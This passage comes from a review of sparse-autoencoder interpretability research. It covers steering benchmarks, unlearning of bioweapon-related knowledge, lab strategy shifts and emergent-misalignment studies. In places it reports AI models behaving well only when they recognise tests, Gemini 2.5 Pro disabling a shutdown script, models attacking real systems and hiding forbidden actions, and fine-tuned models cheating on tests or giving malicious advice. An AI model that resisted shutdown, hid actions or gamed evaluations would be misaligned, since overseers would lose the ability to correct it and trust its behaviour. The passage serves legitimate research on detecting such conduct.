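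| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not applicable |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as latents. Difference in means also beat latents, but less decisively, winning on 59% of concepts when ties counted as half a win. Latents did better than several other methods, including linear probes. Probe directions were excellent at detecting concepts but poor at producing them, so a method's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

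Detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used their labelled examples to choose the latent. Much of the original failure was therefore due to the latents' labels, and the dictionary often did contain a suitable latent. But counting words scored 0.914, so a good score on these synthetic texts was not hard to get. Choosing the latent this way did not improve steering.

### Better ways to choose a latent

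Later researchers found that AxBench had underestimated steering with latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that people had been choosing latents by the text that activates them and should instead choose them by their effect on the output. In one example, strengthening a latent that fired on "primary" had no useful effect, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". By contrast, a latent that promoted "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

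To find latents of the second kind, they first multiply a latent's direction by the matrix that the model uses to produce its output, which shows the tokens that the direction should make more likely. They then strengthen the latent while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much more likely those tokens become. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. They found that few latents scored highly on both this test and a similar test of what a latent responds to.

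The table shows steering scores for Gemma 2 9B on AxBench.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents in the new study, without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents in the new study, with strict selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to the earlier study. Relative to their own unselected latents, the score improved by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The comparison with the baselines probably also favours latents. Each AxBench concept comes from one latent, so discarding a latent seems to remove its concept from the latents' average, while the baselines' averages cover every concept. Even so, the latents' score rose from less than a fifth of prompting's score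 to about half.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) went further and replaced the automatic labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with subjects such as baseball, and looked for latents that fired often on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. With the new labels, latents for several of the forums steered about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Latents and prompts scored nearly the same on the rating for the concept alone.

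Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that a dictionary contains many latents that steer well, but not that it contains the one a user needs, because the method kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags. The method also needs labelled data, although not needing labels was supposed to be an advantage of sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is a hard baseline to match because developers train chat models to follow prompts, but someone who wants a model to talk about baseball has no reason to give up that advantage. They also call steering with latents a form of "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production.

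Choosing the right latent remains difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reported that steering with the latents that had the highest statistical scores did not work best. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) described two latents from a transcoder that both seemed to be about the colour green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect because it dealt with the numerical codes for colours.

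The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking latents and asked it to rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. A score of 0 meant that it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would give 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the text on which the latents fired, and 0.355 when it had information about the output tokens and later latents that each one promotes. The researchers had picked these groups to be confusing, so the result is weak evidence about typical latents. But it shows that the text on which a latent fires, which is the usual evidence for its label, can be almost useless for predicting its effect.

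### Removing dangerous knowledge

Steering can also push a model away from a subject. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They used a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, but counted only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which made it unlikely that the model had guessed. For the older model, this left 172 of the 560 questions it had originally answered correctly.

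Their first experiment tested a latent that fired on text about evolution and adaptation, using a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Setting it to about −20 wherever it fired made the model choose a wrong answer with a probability above 0.99, while barely affecting its predictions on ordinary text. The change worked for 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options.

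To remove more knowledge from the newer model, Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues discarded latents that fired often on Wikipedia text and selected the 10, 20 or 50 remaining latents that fired most often on text about biological weapons. They compared intervening on these latents with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text while trying to preserve them elsewhere. The two methods removed similar amounts of knowledge. Intervening on the latents did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography and US history, but seemed to do less damage to predictions on ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that either dictionaries or the ways of using them would have to improve a lot.

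They also tested whether the dictionary's directions mattered, by letting the chosen latents determine when to intervene but pushing the activation along the directions of random latents. Gemma 2 2B forgot much less with the random directions. In the older model they worked just as well, so the dictionary had apparently served only to detect biology, and almost any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

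Neither method reliably erases knowledge. Changing activations doesn't alter the model's weights, so anyone who can run the model without the change can recover the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues also cite other researchers who removed a single direction from the activations and recovered much of the knowledge that RMU had hidden.

Research on this use has continued. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) argued for a conditional version of the same intervention. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) proposed a contrastive sparse autoencoder for the task, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) studied the effect of dictionary size.

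### Comparisons that dictionaries won

A few comparisons did favour dictionaries. In a 2024 experiment, Karvonen and other researchers tried to stop a model from using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when it wrote code. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, removing latents worked better than the baselines when labelled data were scarce. Also in 2024, Sam Marks and his co-authors deleted gender-related latents to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies. They used no examples labelled by gender.

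Smith and colleagues called the few successes with clear baselines "somewhat niche or contrived". Their example was regular expressions, which are a simple concept that a dictionary could probably capture in a latent. Harmful intent is much vaguer and matters more for safety. They accepted that any single failure might only mean that the task was a poor fit for dictionaries. But they argued that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where dictionaries clearly beat the baselines.

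Other researchers found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, which made the gender experiment less impressive. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, accepted that the task had been easier than he thought. He still believed in the approach, because not every bias will have such a simple fix and most other methods need data that isolate the unwanted concept. He thought interpretability had the most to offer when neither the fix nor the data were available. A participant in the Google DeepMind discussion doubted that this would happen often, since people could put the same effort into creating the data.

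### What a perfect dictionary should achieve

Marks also disputed what the detection tests had shown. Even a dictionary that split activations perfectly into understandable parts, he argued, might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. Some algebra supports him. If a dictionary rebuilds every activation exactly, so that x = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … , then a linear probe with weights w computes

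w·x = c₁(w·d₁) + c₂(w·d₂) + …

The ordinary probe is therefore already a weighted sum of the latents. A perfect dictionary gives it no new information, so the only change is that the probe is restricted to a few latents. This helps if the property depends on a few concepts but hurts if it depends on many. For example, if a property is the sum of 40 independent concepts that matter equally, the sum of any 16 has a correlation of only √(16/40), or about 0.63, with the property, while an ordinary probe can use all 40.

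On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. Marks thought a negative result would count against interpretability in general as much as against sparse autoencoders. He considered it fairer to have a person read the labels and decide which latents a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model instead of a person. Removing the latents it judged irrelevant raised AUROC on altered test data by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, much less than AUROC had fallen when the data changed.

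Smith and colleagues had similar doubts about their own experiment. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. If that was wrong, even a perfect dictionary would fail their test. Or the assumption might be right, but the dictionary might have missed some of the concepts or learned distorted versions of them. They also realised that a dictionary can represent misleading patterns as clearly as relevant ones. For example, if the harmful examples in the training data have unusual punctuation, a punctuation latent makes that pattern easier for a sparse probe to use. They guessed that several of these explanations were true, but could not tell how much each contributed.

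A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* raised another problem, that the broader study used one layer for every task. The model may represent some concepts as directions only in other layers, or in none. An ordinary probe can then combine more weak clues than a probe limited to 16 latents. Someone who replied agreed that this favoured ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

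Nanda replied to Marks that people want to detect harmful intent, and if linear probes can do it and sparse autoencoders can't, that counts against sparse autoencoders whatever the reason. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but the size of the gap worried him. He took this to mean that the dictionary had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or because the dictionary was bad. He added that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

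The results for few-latent probes do not settle this argument, because Marks's objection applies to them directly and the team's descriptions of the gap differ. The probe trained on the full reconstruction is better evidence for Nanda's side. It could use any number of latents, and a perfect dictionary would have reproduced the activation exactly, so the probe would have lost nothing. Its loss of 0.04 to 0.05 out of distribution therefore came from what these particular dictionaries left out.

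## Google DeepMind's decision and the responses to it

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their probing results on 26 March 2025. They wrote that they were now less excited about research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders, and that they would explore other areas "at least for the short term". They were "not committing to giving up on SAEs", and they did not think that the method was useless or that everyone should stop working on it. They could imagine returning to it if they found an important and tractable question, or if someone made significant progress on its main faults.

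### Why the team changed course

The team found the probing results disheartening but would not have changed course over them alone. In the discussion beneath the report, Nanda attributed his change of mind to several failed practical tests, a growing list of faults and a shortage of convincing successes. Most of the successes he knew of either seemed contrived or involved discovering something new, rather than detecting or changing something researchers already had in mind.

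Smith and colleagues also cited three parallel studies with negative results, on probing, unlearning and steering. Members of the team had co-written the first two, so the studies were not fully independent of the team's own work.

The team's main complaint was that sparse autoencoders were getting too much attention, which could be true even if the method was useful. It thought the best justification for the field's large investment had been the hope that sparse autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability. It now thought that they and related methods, such as transcoders, were unlikely to do so soon, and said they "plausibly never will". It therefore speculated that the community was "somewhat over invested", but gave no figure for the right amount of effort.

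The team still recommended several kinds of work on the method. One was to take a known fault, find its cause, change the training to fix it and check that the fault had shrunk. Another was to look for ways to train dictionaries with much less compute, or for simpler clustering methods with similar results. Researchers who no longer expect to find a model's true concepts can accept a slightly worse dictionary if it takes far less compute to train. The team also wanted to keep dictionaries available for debugging puzzling behaviour, having found them useful for this in its own probing data.

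### A failure of the method or of interpretability

Sam Marks, who had disputed what the probing test measured, thought some of this evidence had wider consequences. He argued that when a simpler method matches a dictionary at some task, the dictionary's earlier success becomes less impressive, and fewer tasks turn out to need interpretability. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the simpler method. In one of Anthropic's own experiments, investigators could find a model's hidden flaw by searching its training data by meaning, without looking inside the model. Marks thought this counted almost entirely against the need for interpretability. Linear probes, which are also an interpretability tool, found the same misleading patterns in datasets that latents had found, and that result mostly made the dictionary's success less impressive.

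Marks did not count a linear probe as interpretability if people used it only as a classifier without examining its direction. By that standard, the harmful-intent result was a warning to the whole interpretability field. One participant in the discussion had already reached a similar conclusion and moved from mechanistic interpretability to evaluations and other work with model internals.

How far people had to revise their views depended on what they had hoped sparse autoencoders would do. Another participant now saw them as an unsupervised technique like clustering, useful for partly understanding activations but unlikely to reveal the directions a model really uses. Marks said he had been treating them that way all along. He had not realised how many people valued them as a step towards listing all of a model's features, and he agreed that those people probably had "a big update to make".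 He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

Marks and Nanda also disagreed about how much of interpretability's expected value came from finding problems nobody had anticipated. Marks guessed about 35% and suspected that Nanda would say close to 100%. A lower share makes the failures at detection and steering more worrying. In March, Nanda was unsure whether discovery should be the field's central focus, though he leaned towards yes.

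### Pragmatic interpretability

The team named three areas to explore next: model diffing (finding out what changed between two versions of a model), models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive, and "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. None of these requires a sparse autoencoder, although a dictionary can help with each.

Over the following months the team also gave up the larger ambition of fully reverse-engineering AI models. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, introduced him as someone who had once hoped to do this but no longer did. Wiblin suggested that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help if other techniques filled the gaps.

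On 1 December 2025, eight members of the team set out the new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They ask researchers to begin with a "North Star", a real goal that would help the arrival of human-level AI go well. Researchers can rarely test such a goal directly, so they then choose a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. A proxy task is close to a downstream task and very different from a proxy score such as reconstruction error. To check whether a proxy task is a good one, researchers ask whether success at it would convince them that they had come closer to the goal.

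The essay's main example comes from Anthropic, whose alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the essay appeared, that the vector was simply the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and prompts about talking to a real user.

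Sparse autoencoders did no better than this vector. In 2024 the team would have predicted that the autoencoders would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. Nanda, Engels and colleagues caution that if the vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it, but they did not think this had happened.

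The Google DeepMind team, which had devoted much of 2024 to sparse autoencoders, wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, the team had designed better encoders and found that the method still worked at larger scale. But it had learned little about whether the method could make any activation interpretable, because it did not know how small the reconstruction error had to be or what a smaller one would make possible. It learned much more from practical tests. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were powerful for discovery, but that a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset and study it directly.

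The essay restates the March decision more firmly. The team had moved away from the method because it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". The team still welcomed dictionary research with a real goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, but thought plenty of people were already doing it.

The team's other rule was to try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and could disable a script that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the script even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

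### Objections to the new approach

In a list of common objections, Nanda, Engels and colleagues addressed whether they were just giving up. They answered that, "in a strictly technical sense", they were giving up on complete reverse-engineering, which they considered far out of reach and unnecessary for safety. They still wanted it to remain one bet among many.

Several readers thought the team had given up too much. One argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working only on plans that would succeed within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team had mixed views. It accepted that undirected research might produce the largest discoveries, but thought that interpretability already had more than its share of such research because many researchers enjoy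 it most. It suggested checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project was making progress.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical reply, argues that interpretability methods have overhead that methods which only look at a model's outputs avoid. If both face the same tests, work that scores well will survive whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay's partial answer is to use tests of understanding. Researchers can hide a goal in a model and see whether investigators find it, or use an explanation to predict what an intervention will do. These tests still favour methods that already work, so a technique that needs years of development could fail them and lose support.

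The team's experience in 2024 supports its side of this argument, since after months of better reconstruction scores it still did not know whether the method worked. But this is only one case, chosen by the same people who proposed the rule.

### A second set of free dictionaries

Late in 2025 Google released *Gemma Scope 2*, a much larger set of dictionaries than it had released the year before. It covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Every layer of every model has sparse autoencoders at three places, as well as transcoders. The first Gemma Scope had included only one chat model, and only three of its layers. For the base models, Google added crosscoders, which describe activations from several layers with a single set of latents. For the two smallest sizes, it also trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the MLP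 outputs of the whole model and help researchers trace a computation across layers.

The release is consistent with the decision, though surprising from a company whose interpretability team had moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team had stopped trying to improve the method but still wanted people to have it as a tool. It had complained that dictionaries are very expensive to train, and a free release removes that expense for everyone except Google. The December essay also welcomed shared infrastructure and advised anyone with ready-made cross-layer transcoders to treat them as a standard tool. Callum McDougall, the contact for the release, signed both the March report and the essay.

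The release may also work against the team's advice. The first Gemma Scope led outside researchers to study the models and layers that had dictionaries, and the larger set gives them another reason to keep using a method that the team thought too many people were working on.

### Anthropic keeps its dictionaries

The day after Google DeepMind's report, Anthropic published its most ambitious work yet with sparse dictionaries. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, arrives at its answers. Its 27 authors included Bricken, Templeton and Cunningham, who had led earlier papers on the method. The team used cross-layer transcoders to describe what the MLP layers do, then calculated how strongly each active latent contributed to later latents and to the answer, producing a map called an attribution graph.

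Participants in the Google DeepMind discussion found Anthropic's work exciting, but one saw "a lot of ifs" between it and any direct benefit to safety. Another liked how the researchers pruned the huge graphs and adjusted some latents by hand. This participant thought such adjustments meant giving up the idea that a dictionary reveals a model's true units.

Anthropic continued to use dictionaries in 2026, and its June update called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Researchers usually begin with a conversation in which a model did something worrying, look for the important latents that fired, then use those latents to monitor other conversations or build attribution graphs. The update also describes two practical problems: even a short conversation produces thousands of latent activations, and many of them concern syntax or particular words.

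Three researchers therefore trained an autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. If 50 latents fire on each token, a turn of 500 tokens gives 25,000 activations to read, while an averaged turn gives 50. In one example, a model was asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it and wrongly answered 95. The latents that fired most strongly in an ordinary autoencoder dealt with digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent in the one trained on averages responded to wrong answers in number puzzles.

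Claude judged the averaged latents the better description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for ordinary latents, which often respond to specific phrases. The comparison does not include a simpler method, such as asking a language model to summarise the turn.

### Describing activations in words

By then Anthropic had introduced a method that replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two extra copies of the model they want to study and train them as follows:

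1. The first copy receives an activation from the original model and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from a short list of latents, while this method reconstructs it from a passage of text, which an investigator can read without having to work out what each latent means. Kantamneni had led the broad probing study that found little use for sparse autoencoders, and Marks was also an author of the new paper.

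Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports that the company used the method before releasing two of its models. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations suggests that the method does not produce such descriptions regardless of context.

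Anthropic also tested the new method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the model's training data, an automated investigator found the motivation 12 to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders.

The method shares a weakness with sparse autoencoders, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions. One description claimed that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Readers can check such a claim against the text, but cannot easily check one about what the model was thinking. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training continues, descriptions become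 more useful for predicting behaviour but also include more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested the method on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that has made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in training, but some worsened with longer training.

Researchers found within six months that better reconstruction did not always make the new method more useful, whereas the main practical tests of sparse autoencoders came well over a year after the promising results of 2023. The new method also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, too many for Anthropic to run it on every token of a long conversation.

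Anthropic's researchers have also developed ways to read activations without a dictionary or a second model. The Jacobian lens estimates how a change in an activation at one layer would affect the model's output, averages this over many tokens, and uses the result to identify the concepts present at that layer. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version that groups similar activations before averaging and discards the groups that give poor readings.

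### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change much like the one Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had historically tried to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components. Over the previous year it had shifted to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of studying how models think at different levels of detail.

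Google DeepMind's reason was disappointment with what its tools could do, while Lindsey emphasised how much Anthropic now needed such tools. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its text can miss more of what it is doing. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Sparse dictionaries may well help with such investigations, but Anthropic's team no longer treats a full decomposition as its main aim.

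### Groups that kept the larger goal

Leaving sparse autoencoders and leaving the goal of complete understanding are separate decisions, and some researchers made only the first.

| Group | Sparse dictionaries | Complete understanding of a network |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Less research on the method since March 2025, but a large release of dictionaries | Dropped as the team's goal by December 2025 |
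| Anthropic | Still in use, alongside newer tools | No longer the main focus by December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Also trained models designed to need no dictionary | Pursued in small models |
| Goodfire | Some researchers now prefer to study neurons directly | Some researchers more hopeful than before |

In November 2025, Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, and several OpenAI colleagues published small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so a researcher can follow a simple computation from start to finish. Anthropic's unsuccessful 2023 attempt had instead limited how many neurons could fire. Models with so few connections are inefficient to train and far weaker than commercial ones, so the approach does not yet explain the models that people use.

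Goodfire's researchers went further in November 2026. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own neurons, which the field had largely abandoned in favour of dictionaries. Curt Tigges had earlier helped to build SAELens. Cammarata argues in a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers do not need to untangle a network before they study it, and that the field's outlook may be much better than he had feared. If he is right, sparse autoencoders were an indirect route to a goal that the field can still reach.

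### Publication after March 2025

Academic publication on sparse autoencoders rose after the decision. Counts by Lamsiyah and colleagues average 4.4 studies a month for 2025 and about 7 a month for 2026 up to October, although publication delays explain some of the increase. The method's share of interpretability research may still have fallen, because researchers were also publishing on newer methods.

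On LessWrong, by contrast, tagged posts fell from about six a month in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.7 a month over the rest of that year, then levelled off at about 2.5 a month from January to April 2026. The report probably sped up a decline that had begun in 2024.

Safety researchers thus seem to have cut back on sparse autoencoders while academic work on them grew. The method also remained in use. That November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) listed three foundations for most current tools: learned features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders, directions such as those found by probes, and models that describe activations in words.

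## Uses that held up after the reassessment

Sparse dictionaries kept most of their value in work where researchers do not know in advance which concept they are looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend the method on this basis in *Position*. The detection and steering tests that dictionaries lost used concepts named beforehand, such as whether a name belonged to a basketball player. In the successes the paper reviews, researchers had to find the concept. They wanted to know what makes people click on a headline, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers, and the dictionary gave them a manageable list of candidates.

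In most of these successes, researchers then checked the candidates by other means. If a latent suggests that headlines about surprise get more clicks, a person or a language model can label every headline for surprise and test the idea directly. That test doesn't use the latent, so it does little harm if the latent missed some of those headlines, but in a monitor for dangerous requests every miss is an error.

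Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were known, and Peng and Movva had developed one of the two main examples. The distinction also leaves open whether dictionaries are the best tool for discovery. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's report, the participant who compared dictionaries to clustering thought this was still unclear, especially in comparison with methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor an expensive training run.

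### Flaws in a dataset

Google DeepMind's team made one such discovery in the data for its harmful-intent test. The harmful requests came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers looked at the latents whose average activity differed most between the two groups. One of the best at separating them seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well partly by detecting questions. They also found differences in formatting, such as examples that ended in brackets, and removed these before the final tests.

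Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the questions using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by running an ordinary probe over general text and reading the passages that scored highest. Smith and colleagues guessed that this would have worked for them too, given more time. The dictionary therefore probably saved them time without being essential. It also helped the linear probes, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts from the uncleaned data and done worse on new examples.

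### Hypotheses from labelled text

The best direct evidence for dictionaries comes from a similar task in social science. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as headlines and their click rates. Their method, HypotheSAEs, works as follows:

1. A commercial embedding model converts each text into a list of 1,536 numbers.
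2. A sparse autoencoder with about a thousand latents learns to rebuild these lists.
3. A regression with an L1 penalty picks out the few latents that best predict the outcome.
4. GPT-4o compares texts on which each of these latents fires strongly and weakly, and writes a description of the difference. The description is the hypothesis.

The dictionary describes the contents of one dataset, so it can be about 10,000 times smaller than the one for GPT-4. It does not explain how a chat model works internally.

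A description never matches its latent exactly, and Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this can cost. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts with a property and texts without it, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m)/q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall. The denominator q is the smaller of the share of texts on which the latent does not fire and the share that do not fit the description. Suppose a latent fires on 5% of headlines and separates their outcomes by 0.30, and its description also fits 5% of headlines, with precision and recall of 0.9. The description must then separate the outcomes by at least 0.30 − 0.1/0.95, or about 0.19. A clear latent with an accurate label is therefore enough for this purpose, whether or not it matches a concept in any model.

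The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods on headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches. BERTopic groups texts by topic. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons. HypoGeniC asks a language model for hypotheses and refines them. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and a hypothesis counted as significant if it helped predict the outcome on new texts even after accounting for the other 19.

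| Method | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 | Cost for the speeches | Time for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but it relied partly on hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the whole meal. The dictionary's hypotheses were more specific and mentioned food poisoning or dishonest business practices.

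Some of the hypotheses were also new. An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republicans from Democrats, and counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrases. For instance, one hypothesis was that Democrats are more likely to criticise oil companies. The earlier list had only the phrase "oil companies" as a sign of a Democrat, which doesn't show the speaker's attitude.

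These are large margins on a task that people outside interpretability care about. The method's developers ran the comparison, though, and used language models from 2024. One weakness of prompting was that a model could consider only a few examples at a time, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) applied it to economics, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) added a way to control for other variables when selecting latents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used latents to find signs of machine-written text, then built classifiers from them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a visual tool for examining a text classifier's errors.

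After co-writing Google DeepMind's negative report, Smith and Nanda also co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which presents a toolkit for analysing data. One hypothesis the toolkit produced was that Grok-4 asks users for more context far more often than GPT-5 does. Another was about punctuation at the ends of sentences, so a person still has to pick out the interesting hypotheses.

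### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Comparing a model before and after training is a similar problem, because researchers can see that its behaviour changed without knowing which concept explains the change. In early 2025, researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice about subjects such as health and law. A version trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

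The team trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the original model's middle layer. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and found the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most after fine-tuning. It then steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly made the original model malicious and the fine-tuned ones less so. The strongest, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, fired on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play a character without rules. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

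These latents suggested an explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character as it learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. Its activity rose clearly when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but malicious answers didn't appear until 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model gave no malicious answers on the team's main test, but it was more deceptive on others.

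Simpler methods could do much of this. Removing a difference-in-means direction, computed from aligned and misaligned answers, cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). This controls the behaviour very well but does not explain it. Wang and colleagues also found a clue to the explanation without using a sparse autoencoder. A reasoning model rewarded for bad answers sometimes wrote about having a "bad boy" persona, which they could see only because the model wrote out its reasoning.

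The dictionary's main contribution was therefore a set of named hypotheses. The team wrote that it made progress faster with the dictionary than with simpler approaches, though it was judging from experience rather than from a measured comparison. It also called its case relatively straightforward, because it already knew about the bad behaviour and could easily reproduce it. When the team ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100. Somebody who did not know what had gone wrong might have spotted these latents, but would have had no known behaviour to test them on.

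The finding has since held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open models before and after such fine-tuning and found increases in latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation. Steering a normal model with a single latent made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text matching these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

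### Checks before releasing Claude models

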